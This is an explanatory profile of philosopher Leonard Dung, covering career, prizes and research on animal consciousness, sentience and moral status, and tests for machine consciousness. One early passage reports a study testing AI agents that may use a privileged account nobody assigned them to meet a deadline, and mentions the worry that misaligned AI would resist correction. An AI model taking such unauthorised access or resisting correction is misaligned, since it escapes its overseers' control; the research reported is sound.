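# Leonard Dung: career and work on animal consciousness, AI suffering and AI risk

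## Who is Leonard Dung, and what has the career been so far?

Leonard Dung is a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany, who works on consciousness in animals and machines and on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Dung holds a postdoctoral position at the university's Chair for Philosophy of Mind, according to Dung's own description in April 2026. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a paper of 8 May that Dung co-wrote, lists Dung at the university's Institute of Philosophy II. The German job title, *Wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, covers research and teaching staff below the rank of professor. Most of Dung's work consists of journal articles, but it also includes a 2025 book on preventing suffering in AI systems.

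A few terms come up constantly in this work. A creature or system is conscious if it has subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be that creature or system. A person under deep general anaesthesia has no such experience, and most people assume that a thermostat never does. Sentience is narrower. Dung (2026), in *Varieties of Sentientism About Moral Standing*, an online talk for Rice University in Houston, explained it as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. In principle a being could be conscious without being sentient, if it saw colours, say, but nothing ever pleased or hurt it. (Some of Dung's papers use "sentience" more loosely, for any conscious experience.)

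A being has moral status, or moral standing, if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but a parked car has no moral status, so kicking it wrongs at most its owner. In the Rice talk, Dung argued that sentience is plausibly enough for moral standing, but that other features, perhaps some forms of agency, may be enough as well. If so, whether a crab or a computer program can suffer affects what people owe to it.

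Misalignment is a separate debate. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its designers intended, whether or not it is conscious. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested AI agents for a related problem on a smaller scale. In one task, an agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline. It can use its own account and request priority, or break the rules by using a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. The larger worry is that a very capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction and take control away from people.

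### Education and posts

Dung took a master's degree in Mind, Language and Embodied Cognition at the University of Edinburgh in 2020 and another in Philosophy at the University of Bonn in 2021. Dung seems to have started the doctorate before finishing the Bonn degree, since Ruhr University Bochum's list of doctoral theses supervised by Albert Newen dates Dung's to 2020–2023. Newen has been a professor of philosophy in Bochum since 2007 (Ruhr University Bochum, *Prof. Dr. Alfred Newen* [sic]) and is the speaker of a research training group on situated cognition. The second supervisor was Colin Allen, a philosopher now at Santa Barbara, California. Dung passed the defence in April 2023.

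The thesis is titled *Animal Consciousness and Beyond: Animal Experience, Feeling Machines and Moral Weight*, so machines were already part of the doctoral project. "Moral weight" means how much a being's interests count when they compete with those of others.

Dung was also a research assistant at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Dung gives no date for the job, but it must fall between 2018 and 2025, when the institute existed, according to its *History of GPI*. The institute's philosophers, economists and psychologists studied questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, impartially understood.

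After the doctorate, Dung became a research fellow at the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR) in Erlangen, in northern Bavaria. The centre is part of the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU). Its dozen or so postdoctoral and doctoral researchers work mostly on the philosophy and ethics of AI, with some projects on perception and pain. According to PAIR's *People* page, its director is Vincent C. Müller, who holds a Humboldt professorship there and previously worked in Eindhoven, Leeds, Oxford and Thessaloniki, among other places.

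According to PAIR, the fellowship ended in September 2024. FAU's record of Dung's publications, *Leonard Dung*, lists four items from 2023 and four from 2024, which suggests that the fellowship began in 2023, most likely after the April defence. Dung still claims affiliate membership of the centre, while PAIR counts Dung among its alumni, but both labels may well describe the same loose connection.

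Dung was back in Bochum by June 2025. That month Ruhr University Bochum held a two-day workshop on *The Edge of Sentience*, a book by Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics, and Dung spoke on both days. Dung's second talk was about emotion, the body and the moral standing of AI and of neural organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown in the laboratory.

Dung announced a stay as a visiting researcher at the LSE in 2026, with Birch as host, but it is unclear whether it took place. Birch directs the LSE's Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience, which opened in autumn 2025. Dung's name was not on the centre's *People* page as of June 2026 or on its *Events* page as of November. This is weak evidence against the visit, since the first page covers staff, students and assistants and the second covers public events, and a visiting philosopher could easily appear on neither.

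Dung and Birch are also among the organisers of a joint workshop on animal minds that Bochum and the LSE scheduled for 9 and 10 February 2026 in Bochum. The other organisers are Newen and Sanja Sreckovic, another Bochum philosopher. *Program and Call for Registration*, which Sekretariat Newen sent to a philosophy mailing list, lists Dung just before Allen, with a talk on how to reconcile research on human and non-human consciousness.

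### Prizes

Two of Dung's prizes were for the dissertation. The Barbara Wengeler Prize, worth €10,000, goes each year to one outstanding dissertation or habilitation in Germany that connects philosophy with cognitive science, neuroscience or AI. (A habilitation is the second, larger thesis that German academics traditionally write to qualify for a professorship.) Dung dates the award to June 2024, but PAIR reported that it was announced in September, at a conference on models of consciousness that PAIR had helped to organise in Bamberg. The jury may have made its decision in June, before the public announcement. Dung gave the prize lecture on 12 June 2025, as the closing talk on the first day of the Bochum workshop on Birch's book.

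Dung's dissertation also won the Wilhelm Hollenberg award in July 2024. This award honours one humanities thesis a year at Ruhr University Bochum, whereas the other dissertation prize drew competitors from different disciplines across the country.

The earlier prizes were for shorter pieces. In April 2022 Dung was one of three joint winners of the best paper award at an LSE conference on comparing welfare between species. In September 2022 Dung placed third among entrants aged 22 and over in an essay contest on *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book about risks to humanity's survival. In June 2023 Dung was one of four winners of a New York University competition for papers on animal or AI consciousness, open to researchers from any discipline up to six years past the doctoral defence. The essay contest was the only one of the three that was not about welfare or consciousness, which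 affects how the career should be described.

### From animal minds to AI risk?

Dung has a doctorate on animal consciousness and has recently published papers on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains). The dates only partly fit the picture of a philosopher of mind who turned to AI risk.

Dung's interest in AI and humanity's long-term future is at least as old as the published work on animals. The oldest entry in Dung's *Selected Talks*, which run from 2020 to 2024, is a student colloquium in Bonn in June 2020 on the ethical significance of the distant future. The next is an April 2021 talk to Effective Altruism Bonn on how to teach machines to be moral. The group is part of a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. Dung's first journal articles did not appear until 2022.

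Still, a student colloquium, a talk to a local group and an essay contest are signs of interest, not yet research. Dung's professional work in 2022 had a different focus. Five of that year's six talks dealt with sentience, consciousness or wellbeing, mostly in animals, and no journal article was about AI risk. Dung's peer-reviewed papers, sorted by main subject, show when this changed.

| Year | Mind, consciousness and moral status | AI agency, alignment and risk | Other |
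|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The count is rough. For instance, the first column includes a paper on the risk of creating AI systems that suffer, which is just as much about AI. But the overall trend is clear. Papers on AI risk began to appear in 2023, the year Dung defended the thesis and probably moved to Erlangen, and they outnumbered those on consciousness in 2024. By 2025 the two were level, and there were also papers on teaching, nudging (steering people's choices without forbidding anything) and method in ethics.

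Dung kept working on consciousness and moral standing after taking up AI risk, and has worked on both subjects within the same year. In June 2023 Dung spoke in New York on non-human consciousness, in Bochum on whether tests of animal consciousness work for artificial systems, and in Bonn on current cases of AI misalignment. In 2026 Dung gave the Rice talk on moral standing on 5 May, and the paper by Roussel and colleagues, which contains a game-theoretic argument that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, is dated 8 May.

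Until about 2024, nearly all of Dung's work was philosophy written for philosophers. Since then Dung has also put out papers in computer science and policy, and in 2025 commented as an expert on AI agency for an article in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German daily.

### Collaborators and teaching

Two of Dung's co-authors, Newen and Luke Kersten, come from the Bochum years. Dung and Newen develop ways of describing animal minds along several dimensions at once, and Dung and Kersten have written on what it would take to build a conscious machine. Kersten was a postdoctoral fellow in Newen's group from July 2021 to 2023, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Visiting Fellows*, so Kersten and Dung overlapped there.

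Dung has both collaborated with François Kammerer and argued against him. Both work on illusionism, the view that consciousness, as philosophers usually describe it, does not exist and only seems to, and on what this view would imply for research on animals and machines. They disagree about ethics. Kammerer argues that introspection is too unreliable to justify the belief that consciousness matters morally. Dung has defended that belief, according to an abstract on PhilArchive, an open archive for philosophy papers. Kammerer has replied in print.

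At Erlangen, Dung worked on AI risk mainly with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a doctoral researcher at PAIR. They have written about the trade-off between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI, and have argued against a race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Christian de Weerd, also at PAIR, shares Dung's older interest in consciousness, and they wrote a paper together on what evolutionary research can tell us about it. Dung, Björn Lundgren and four other colleagues from the centre argued for a global AI ethics. Dung, Müller and two former members of the centre are editing a volume on the state of the art in the philosophy of AI.

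Dung also works with researchers at other institutions and, increasingly, in other disciplines. Simon Friederich and Dung criticise treating AI alignment as a technical project like the wartime Manhattan Project. Florian Mai and Dung ask whether different safety methods would fail independently or all at once. Valen Tagliabue and Dung have studied a language model's preferences as possible evidence about its welfare. For the research on AI agents that take forbidden shortcuts, Dung worked with Jonas Wiedermann-Möller of Bielefeld University and Maksym Andriushchenko, who works at two AI research institutes in Tübingen.

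The paper on a moratorium came mainly from philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Their affiliation is relevant when weighing the argument, although it does not affect whether the mathematics is right.

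Dung's longest-running collaboration outside these fields is with Dominik Balg, on how to teach philosophy. In December 2022, at a colloquium in Tübingen, they presented what they call the emotional resonance theory, about philosophy and the big questions of life. It starts from the familiar disappointment of students who come to philosophy for those questions and find that the academic subject does not move them. In March 2024, at the annual conference of the German society for the teaching of philosophy and ethics, they discussed when lessons should draw on the philosophical tradition and when on current research. Both lines of work led to articles in the journal *Teaching Philosophy* in 2025, one on disappointed students and one on choosing texts, in which Balg and Dung recommend basing the choice on the topic.

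Dung's own courses cover philosophy of mind, philosophy of science, applied ethics, epistemology and philosophy of language, a wider range than the research. The courses in epistemology and philosophy of language include Kantian and Wittgensteinian approaches as well as contemporary ones.

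## What did the doctoral research say about animal consciousness?

Dung's dissertation covers animal experience, machines that can feel, and moral weight. Five of Dung's nine articles from 2022 and 2023 deal mainly with animal experience or the moral importance of experience, and others apply the same ideas to machines.

The research on animals is organised around two questions. The distribution question is which animals are conscious, and the quality question is how experience differs between species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* traces the distinction to an earlier version of the same entry, which Colin Allen, later Dung's second supervisor, wrote in 2000. The two questions need different evidence. If an animal learns to tell two nearly identical patterns apart, this does not show that it experiences anything, since unconscious processing might be enough.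 But if there is already good reason to think the animal is conscious, the result helps describe how detailed its experience is.

### Testing animals that cannot report

Animals cannot say what they experience, so researchers rely on behaviour, and they disagree about which behaviour counts as evidence of consciousness. Some look for particular kinds of learning, others for a preference for painkillers, tool use or susceptibility to visual illusions. In *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, Dung (2022) proposed eight desiderata, or features that make a test for consciousness more convincing. An animal that passes a good test is probably conscious, but one that fails may still be conscious and either lack the intelligence the test requires or behave unlike humans.

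Three desiderata rest on analogy with humans. The philosopher Michael Tye defends a rule he calls Newton's Principle, which says to infer the same cause from the same effect unless there is evidence to the contrary. If people nurse an injured leg because it hurts, an animal that does the same is probably in pain too. Dung accepts the rule but restricts it to behaviour that always depends on consciousness in humans. If people sometimes do the same thing unconsciously, the behaviour has two known mechanisms, and animals may have only the unconscious one. This excludes a lot of behaviour that looks like evidence of consciousness, because patients in a vegetative state sometimes cry out or pull away from things that would normally hurt, and sleepwalkers can drive.

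The best evidence Dung found comes from a 2021 experiment by Ben-Haim and colleagues on rhesus monkeys. A target appeared on one side of a screen, just after a cue on the opposite side. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, monkeys learned to use it and found the target faster. When it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, it slowed them down. Humans showed the same pattern, and they reported seeing the long cues but not the short ones. So the monkeys, too, seem to process what they see both consciously and unconsciously.

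This argument has a gap, because a longer cue is also a stronger signal, and strong signals may simply be easier to learn from. Dung therefore recommends methods that change whether a subject sees a stimulus consciously while changing the stimulus itself as little as possible. In backward masking, for instance, a second image follows the first so quickly that the subject never becomes aware of the first. Researchers have found masking effects in rats.

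Three further desiderata come from theories of consciousness. These theories contradict one another, but many of them link consciousness to selective attention, combining information from many sources, or metacognition (keeping track of one's own mental states). A test that reveals one of these abilities is useful even if researchers haven't settled which theory is right. The last desideratum is that success on one test in a set should go together with success on the others, as would be expected if consciousness is what enables animals to pass them.

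Dung applied the list to motivational trade-offs, which many researchers treat as a sign of pain. In a 2008 experiment by Millsopp and Laming, goldfish received electric shocks in the part of the tank where they fed. They tried to feed there less often as the shocks got stronger, but tolerated more when they were hungrier.

| Desideratum | Do trade-offs meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1a. Human-like behaviour that is not a simple reflex | Yes |
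| 1b. Evidence that the behaviour depends on consciousness in humans | No direct evidence |
| 1c. Two opposed responses that match conscious and unconscious perception in humans | No |
| 2a. Selective attention | Unclear |
| 2b. Complex integration of information | Apparently, and this is their main appeal |
| 2c. Metacognition | No |
| 3a. Masking or a similar method | No, there is no obvious way to mask hunger or a shock |
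| 3b. Correlation with other signs of consciousness | Dung gives no verdict |

Even the main appeal is in doubt, because the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, also makes simple trade-offs, and few people think it is conscious. A 2022 experiment on bumblebees by Gibbons and colleagues is harder to dismiss. The bees had to weigh heat against sugar water they could not smell, so they had to remember which feeder held the better solution. Nobody has shown whether the worm can make trade-offs from memory.

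Irvine's objection is an instance of a more general check that Mason and Lavery developed. They look at plants, spinal cords disconnected from the brain, animals without the higher parts of the brain, and people who are anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. If these pass a test, the test is probably not a test of consciousness. Many popular tests fail the check, including some forms of trace conditioning, in which a subject learns that one stimulus predicts another despite a delay between them. Dung applied similar reasoning to plants in a 2023 commentary, whose abstract is on PhilArchive. If a plant shows a supposed sign of animal sentience, the plant may be sentient, or the sign may be inadequate.

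Dung accepts weaker evidence for policy than for science. Crump, Birch and colleagues drew up eight criteria for sentience, focused on pain, to advise on policy. Dung considers these criteria rather weak evidence for scientific purposes, but good enough to decide which animals the law should protect as a precaution.

### Ten dimensions of consciousness

*Profiles of animal consciousness* (Dung and Newen, 2023), a joint article in the journal *Cognition*, describes animal experience along ten dimensions instead of ranking species on one scale. According to Ruhr University Bochum's press release on the article, *How consciousness in animals could be researched* (2023), animal consciousness is not like a light switch that is either on or off. This comparison suits the question of what an animal's experience is like better than the question of which animals are conscious, since whether an animal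 has any experience at all may well be a yes-or-no matter.

Dung and Newen started from a 2020 framework by Birch, Schnell and Clayton, which has five dimensions: the richness of perception, the richness of good and bad feeling, unity at a time, unity over time, and self-consciousness. They objected that this framework does not separate the two questions. They also added dimensions, including the sense of controlling one's actions and the sense that one's body is one's own. Three of their ten dimensions are ways of processing information that are typical of conscious creatures, rather than features of experience.

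Each dimension has tests, which Dung and Newen sort into strong and weak indicators of consciousness. One strong indicator, if clearly present, is strong evidence that an animal is conscious, and several are compelling evidence. A single weak indicator only justifies more research, but many weak ones, present to a high degree, are intermediate evidence. To build a profile, Dung and Newen score each dimension from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The two unity dimensions get two scores each, so a profile contains twelve scores.

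| Dimension | Some of the tests | Indicator | Rodents | Primates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | Sorting objects, combining senses | Weak | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative richness | Play, trade-offs, optimism or pessimism | Weak | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluative intensity | Pain behaviour plus neural evidence | Strong | 0 | 0 |
| Unity of the world, at a time | Transfer of learning between the eyes | Strong | 2 | 3 |
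| Unity of the world, over time | Memory for objects, motion illusions | Strong | 2 | 3 |
| Unity of the self, at a time | Bodily awareness, mirror test | Strong | 0 | 3 |
| Unity of the self, over time | Memory of past events, planning | Strong | 2 | 3 |
| Experience of agency | Holding back a response, waiting for a reward | Strong | 2 | 3 |
| Experience of ownership | Rubber-hand illusion | Strong | 2 | 2 |
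| Reasoning | Tool use, monitoring uncertainty | Weak | 2 | 3 |
| Learning | Trace conditioning, imitation | Weak | 2 | 3 |
| Abstraction | Concepts, perspective-taking | Weak | 3 | 3 |

The scores for rodents show how the method works. Mice fall for a version of the rubber-hand illusion in which they treat an artificial tail as their own. Dung and Newen know of no other good evidence that rodents experience their bodies as theirs, so they give rodents a 2 for ownership. Rodents also get a 2 for agency, because rats can wait for a larger reward, but less reliably and for shorter periods than primates. Rats also play hide-and-seek, which Dung and Newen take as evidence of perspective-taking. This and the ability to form categories give rodents a 3 for abstraction. They get a 0 for unity of the self at a time, because no rodent has passed the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise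 a mark on its own body, and Dung and Newen know of no particular evidence for bodily awareness.

Species score 0 by default until someone finds evidence, so this 0 does not mean that rats lack a unified self. The scores are likely to underestimate animals and to rise with further research. The evidence on rodents also comes from rats, mice and others, and Dung and Newen warn that pooling evidence in this way may make a group appear to have a combination of abilities that no single species in it has.

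Dung and Newen tentatively conclude that rodents and primates have the same kind of consciousness profile, with the primate one more pronounced, because rodents never score higher than primates. But the scale makes this result almost inevitable, since primates have the maximum on ten of the twelve scores and other animals could score higher only on ownership or intensity. Dung and Newen chose the dimensions by starting from human experience, and they note that a different selection could change the ranking. If a comparison of humans and dogs split perception into separate senses, dogs would probably score higher on smell.

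The labels "strong" and "weak" can also be questioned. In 2022 Dung wanted evidence that a behaviour depends on consciousness in humans. Dung and Newen relaxed this requirement in their 2023 article, arguing that a search for human-like signs will miss animals whose consciousness shows itself differently. They count memory of what happened where and when as a strong indicator, although no human experiment has shown that it requires consciousness. Trace conditioning is among their weak indicators, despite some experimental evidence that it depends on consciousness in humans. They give reasons for their choices and call the division a pragmatic idealisation, but much of it rests on judgement.

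In 2025, in *Philosophical Studies*, they extended the approach from consciousness to animal cognition in general, calling it the "multidimensional profile methodology". As before, researchers choose several dimensions of an ability, find tests for each and compare the resulting profiles. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026), which Newen wrote with others but not with Dung, applies this method to empathy, so that the question is no longer simply whether a species has it.

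The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also favors profiles over a single scale of consciousness and cites Dung and Newen for the idea, but Birch co-wrote both the entry and the earlier five-dimensional framework, so the endorsement is not independent. *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* (2025) mildly criticizes accounts of this type for treating the self as a part of consciousness rather than as a topic in its own right. If this criticism is correct, the three self-related dimensions need rethinking, but the other seven could stay. The ceiling on the scores seems to be a more serious problem because it affects every comparison with primates.

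### How well or badly can an animal's life go?

Profiles of experience matter for ethics if some kinds of experience make a life better or worse than others. In *Dimensions of animal wellbeing*, Dung (2023) used the five dimensions of Birch and colleagues to examine which kinds do. Its key concept is an animal's capacity for wellbeing, the range between the best and the worst that its life can realistically reach. This capacity matters whenever people have to choose whom to help. If conditions on a fish farm push a salmon's wellbeing down to −9 rather than −3, the suffering is three times as bad, and the case for preventing it is much stronger.

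Dung's working hypothesis is that the wellbeing of most animals consists entirely of conscious experience. Ordinary hedonism counts only pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but Dung leaves open whether neutral ones also count. To test this, Dung imagines beings that only perceive their surroundings and never feel good or bad, and asks whether their lives could go better or worse for them. Dung is torn, but concludes that even if perception alone affects wellbeing, its effect is tiny compared with that of pain or joy.

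The most important feature is intensity. A cluster headache is far worse than a pinch, even if the headache is a simple experience. The number of good or bad feelings an animal can have at once also matters, as does the speed of its experience. If one animal has more moments of experience per second than another, a minute of pain lasts longer for it. One possible clue to this speed is the frequency at which a flickering light begins to look steady, which is about 60 flashes per second for humans, 87 for chickens and 145 for tsetse flies. But this frequency measures the speed of vision, and Dung treats it only as a fallible sign of the speed of experience.

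An animal with a less unified mind could have a greater capacity for wellbeing. Some researchers suspect that an octopus has several separate streams of consciousness. If each stream can contain as much suffering or enjoyment as an ordinary animal's, the wellbeing of the streams should be added up, and the octopus would have an unusually large capacity for both.

Intensity is also the hardest feature to compare. Preference tests only show how much an animal wants one thing relative to another. If one species felt everything three times as strongly as another, its choices could look the same. This is why every species has a 0 for intensity in the *Cognition* article. The framework can describe many differences between a rat and a monkey, but it cannot yet determine how much a rat's pain should count relative to a monkey's.

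### What if consciousness is an illusion?

All of this presupposes that subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, exists. Illusionists deny that it does, so they seem committed to the view that no animal is conscious. Dung argued in a 2022 article that illusionism is independent of scepticism about animal consciousness and does not commit illusionists to it in any interesting sense.

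Illusionism applies to people as much as to crabs, so it gives no reason to draw a line between them. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Dung adds that if illusionism is true, phenomenal consciousness does not give anything intrinsic value. An illusionist who still thinks that human pain matters must then explain why in some other way, perhaps by appealing to the states that people mistake for phenomenal experience. Whether animals have those states is an open question, much like whether they are conscious, and tests of attention, learning and pain behaviour could still help to answer it.

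Dung returned to the subject in a 2025 article with François Kammerer in *Philosophical Psychology*. They examined what illusionism implies for research on non-human consciousness, which on this view might seem to study an imaginary object, a "chimera". Dung thinks the earlier argument already suggests a way to continue such research by describing its object differently.

### Why should sentience matter morally?

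Most people find it obvious that suffering matters. Whether sentience is what gives a being moral status is more controversial, and Dung has defended the idea against several objections. (The articles from 2022 and 2024 use "sentience" in the loose sense, for any conscious experience, and the 2026 talk uses it in the narrow one.)

In 2022, Dung rejected a practical objection to using sentience as the criterion for how to treat animals and AI systems. The objection is that decisions about their treatment cannot wait, but nobody will know in the foreseeable future which of them are sentient. The work on tests weakens this objection, because evidence can reduce uncertainty without removing it. Dung and Newen cite the 2022 article for the claim that even a provisional attribution of consciousness may justify some protection, such as a right not to suffer unnecessary and possibly painful harm.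 This seems right, since a criterion can be useful before anyone can apply it with certainty, but sentience gives little guidance where there is almost no evidence of whether it is present.

Other, more fundamental objections would apply even if everyone knew exactly which beings were conscious. In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung (2024) replied to two that start from physicalism, the view that consciousness is ultimately physical.

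According to the indeterminacy argument, there may be no sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious creatures, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. Some animals would then be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. If moral status cannot be indeterminate in this way, it cannot be based on consciousness.

People believe that consciousness matters largely because of introspection. Pain, for instance, seems bad as soon as one attends to it. Kammerer argues that if physicalism is true, introspection is unreliable about consciousness, so it cannot justify the belief that consciousness has this special importance. On this argument, pain could still matter for some other reason, such as that creatures want it to stop.

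Later in 2024, Kammerer wrote in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that Dung's defence had three flaws and that phenomenal consciousness is probably not morally significant. This seems to be the last published article in their direct exchange.

Dung took a more cautious position in a talk in May 2026. Dung gave four reasons for sentientism, the view that moral standing is grounded in sentience: it gives plausible verdicts about which beings matter, it helps to explain why they matter, it respects the idea that what is good for someone must somehow resonate with them, and introspection supports it. But the limits Dung listed included doubts about introspection, the difficulty of knowing who is sentient, and the possibility that some forms of agency also ground moral standing.

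Dung therefore gave up what the abstract calls "exceptionalist" sentientism, the view that sentience has a unique role in morality. He kept "modest" sentientism, the view that sentience is plausibly but not certainly enough for moral standing, and that in practice people should give significant weight to other criteria.

This brings Dung closer to Kammerer in practice, whether or not Kammerer's reply was the reason, because both would now consider more than sentience when deciding how to treat an animal. They still disagree about whether experience itself matters, and much depends on whether Dung's other three reasons are independent of introspection. If people's only reason for finding it plausible that a dog matters and a stone does not is that they know from their own case what pain is like, Kammerer's doubts apply to that judgement too. If the judgement has other support, modest sentientism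 can still be defended even if introspection is a poor guide.

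## How did Dung extend this research to AI consciousness and suffering?

In a 2023 article in *Erkenntnis*, Dung argued that the best tests of animal consciousness are also good tests of machine consciousness, as long as nobody built the machine to pass them. Most researchers had assumed that these tests would not work for machines. When an animal behaves as people do when they are conscious, its nervous system and evolutionary history are reasons to think that similar processes cause the behaviour, but a computer has neither of these in common with people.

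A machine can also pass a test without being conscious. Some forms of trace conditioning, a kind of learning across a delay, seem to require consciousness in humans, for instance. But a programmer could reproduce them with a small memory and a few if-then rules, and nobody would think the resulting program was conscious. Behavioural tests generally have this problem because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Tests based on a system's inner structure are less prone to this problem, but they depend on a contested theory of consciousness. Dung therefore keeps the behavioural tests but applies them only to some machines.

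### Machines built to pass the test

The restriction comes from the philosophy of science. A hypothesis is ad hoc if someone constructs it only to fit one piece of evidence and nothing else supports it. Most philosophers of science think evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone adjusted the theory afterwards to fit it. Dung applies the same reasoning to machines. If designers built a system to pass a test, that already explains why it passes. Success is more surprising, and consciousness a better explanation of it, when the test played no part in the design.

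Dung gives no exact definition of an ad hoc machine, but lists some signs. A machine is probably ad hoc if its designers trained it on the test or on a very similar task, or if nobody would have considered it a candidate for consciousness otherwise. It is probably not ad hoc if the ability surprised its designers, or if they were trying to copy the mechanisms that some theory links to consciousness. Their intentions are only a clue, because two physically identical machines have the same status whatever their builders wanted. A machine can be ad hoc for one test and not for another, and it can be more or less ad hoc.

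Dung recommends two tests for machine consciousness that are not ad hoc. The first adapts a proposal by Jonathan Birch. Researchers look for several abilities that consciousness seems to help with in humans, such as trace conditioning, linking stimuli from different senses, and adapting quickly when a learned rule is reversed. They then use masking to see whether these abilities disappear together while others remain. The second is the cueing task that Ben-Haim and colleagues gave to monkeys and humans, in which long and very short cues have opposite effects. To rule out signal strength as the explanation, researchers can check whether the abilities from the first test appear at the same cue length.

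Dung concludes that people should treat a machine as conscious if it passes both tests and is not ad hoc. The evidence would be no weaker than for bees or octopuses, whose nervous systems are very different from ours. As with animals, failing would show little about whether the machine is conscious, because it might lack anything like perception or have a form of consciousness unlike ours. Neither test detects pleasure or pain, so a machine that passed both might still be unable to suffer.

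### Are language models ad hoc?

Tests that rely on conversation are clearly ad hoc by Dung's criteria. The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed asking an AI about reincarnation, out-of-body experiences and similar ideas, on the assumption that only a conscious system would grasp them. She would cut the system off from the internet and limit what it learns about consciousness. Dung doubts that this can work, since the system must know enough to understand the questions but not enough to work out the expected answers. Ordinary language models learn without such limits from enormous amounts of human writing, including writing about consciousness, so their fluent descriptions of an inner life are poor evidence that they have one.

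Passing the masking and cueing tests might be some evidence of consciousness, because training a model to predict text does not obviously train it to respond to masked stimuli as people do. But a model that only processes text has no clear equivalent of seeing something for 17 milliseconds, so researchers would first have to find one.

A broader worry is that the behaviour of language models derives from human behaviour. *Behaviourism's revenge*, an article on relationships between people and AI, credits this point to Schwitzgebel and Pober. If a model resembles people because it learned to imitate them, the resemblance may be explained without consciousness. Dung's account can accommodate this, since a training task may prepare a system for a test without anyone intending it. But imitating humans is such a broad task that it is hard to find a behavioural test for which a language model is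 clearly not ad hoc. The method seems better suited to machines that learned in some other way.

Babic and Wilson (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*. They examine the main answers to the traditional question of how anyone can know that others have minds. They argue that even if an answer works for other people and some animals, it is unlikely to establish whether an AI system is conscious.

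### Can silicon implement consciousness?

These tests matter only if computers can be conscious. In *Implementing artificial consciousness*, Dung and Kersten (2024) reply to what they call implementationalism, the view that ordinary computers could not be conscious even if computationalism is true. Computationalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Implementationalists say that a computer only simulates the relevant computations, much as a weather program simulates rain without getting anything wet.

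Dung and Kersten argue mainly against a proposal by the philosopher Derek Shiller, who suggests three conditions for implementing a computation. The system's functional states must relate fairly directly to its physical parts. The parts must play their roles through their own causal powers, as the chemicals in a bomb do, whereas a book has its effects only through its readers. The parts must also persist over time instead of being constantly replaced. Dung and Kersten accept that conventional computers meet none of these conditions.

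Shiller supports the conditions with a thought experiment about a huge brain whose neurons fire in apparently random patterns, and a spreadsheet of rules for reinterpreting every firing. Under these rules, the activity exactly matches that of a human brain, but the rules have no effect on the neurons. Few people would call this brain conscious. Even without this example, there has to be some limit on what counts as implementing a computation, because otherwise a wall could be interpreted as running any program.

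Dung and Kersten answer with a dilemma. If Shiller's conditions apply to all computation, laptops do not compute, which is absurd. If the conditions apply only to the computations involved in consciousness, they need a separate justification. Someone who grants that computation may be enough for consciousness has no obvious reason to set a higher standard for implementing these computations than for any others. They compare setting a higher standard to saying that what it is for parts to make up a house depends on whether the parts are wooden or concrete.

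They prefer the mechanistic account, which they take mainly from Gualtiero Piccinini. On this account, a physical system computes if it meets three requirements:

- It is a mechanism with a function, and the organisation of its parts explains what it does.
- It can compute at least one mathematical function, turning inputs into outputs according to a rule.
- It processes states that different materials could realise. The timing and rate of a neuron's spikes, for instance, could also occur in a silicon circuit.

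Laptops and artificial neural networks qualify as computing mechanisms, but digestive systems do not. Dung and Kersten argue that the account also explains why Shiller's conditions are appealing. The parts of a computing mechanism must cause its behaviour and usually have to last for a while, but neither requirement excludes laptops.

The dilemma is a strong objection to anyone who holds both that computation is enough for consciousness and that computers cannot be conscious. But a critic can avoid it by giving up the first claim. Dung and Kersten acknowledge this and say they do little to rule out views on which consciousness depends on biology.

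### Does consciousness need biology?

The two main views of this kind are that consciousness requires a carbon-based, biological material, and that it requires fine-grained biological functions, such as metabolism or synchronised activity across the whole brain, that standard digital computers cannot perform.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Seth says that life need not be carbon-based and that the view does not rely on a mysterious life force. He gives reasons to doubt that AI is or could be conscious, but does not try to prove that a conscious artefact is impossible. Such an artefact might have to be much more like a living thing than a conventional computer is.

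Dung's most direct positive argument against biological requirements is in the manuscript *Consciousness without biology*. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, the laws of nature allow some non-biological creatures to be conscious, including conventional AI systems. Dung calls this the anticipatory argument, because it draws on what science would eventually find:

1. People should believe what an ideal scientific process would conclude.
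2. An ideal science of consciousness would attribute consciousness to some possible AI systems.
3. So people should believe that some possible AI systems would be conscious.

The second premise relies on the iterative natural kind strategy, in which researchers treat consciousness as a real category in nature, as chemists treat gold. They start from cases that almost everyone accepts, find out which features occur together, and use the results to revise both their tests and their idea of the category. Chemists, for instance, no longer define gold by its colour. An ideal version of this process could likewise show that features of conscious humans that seemed essential are not.

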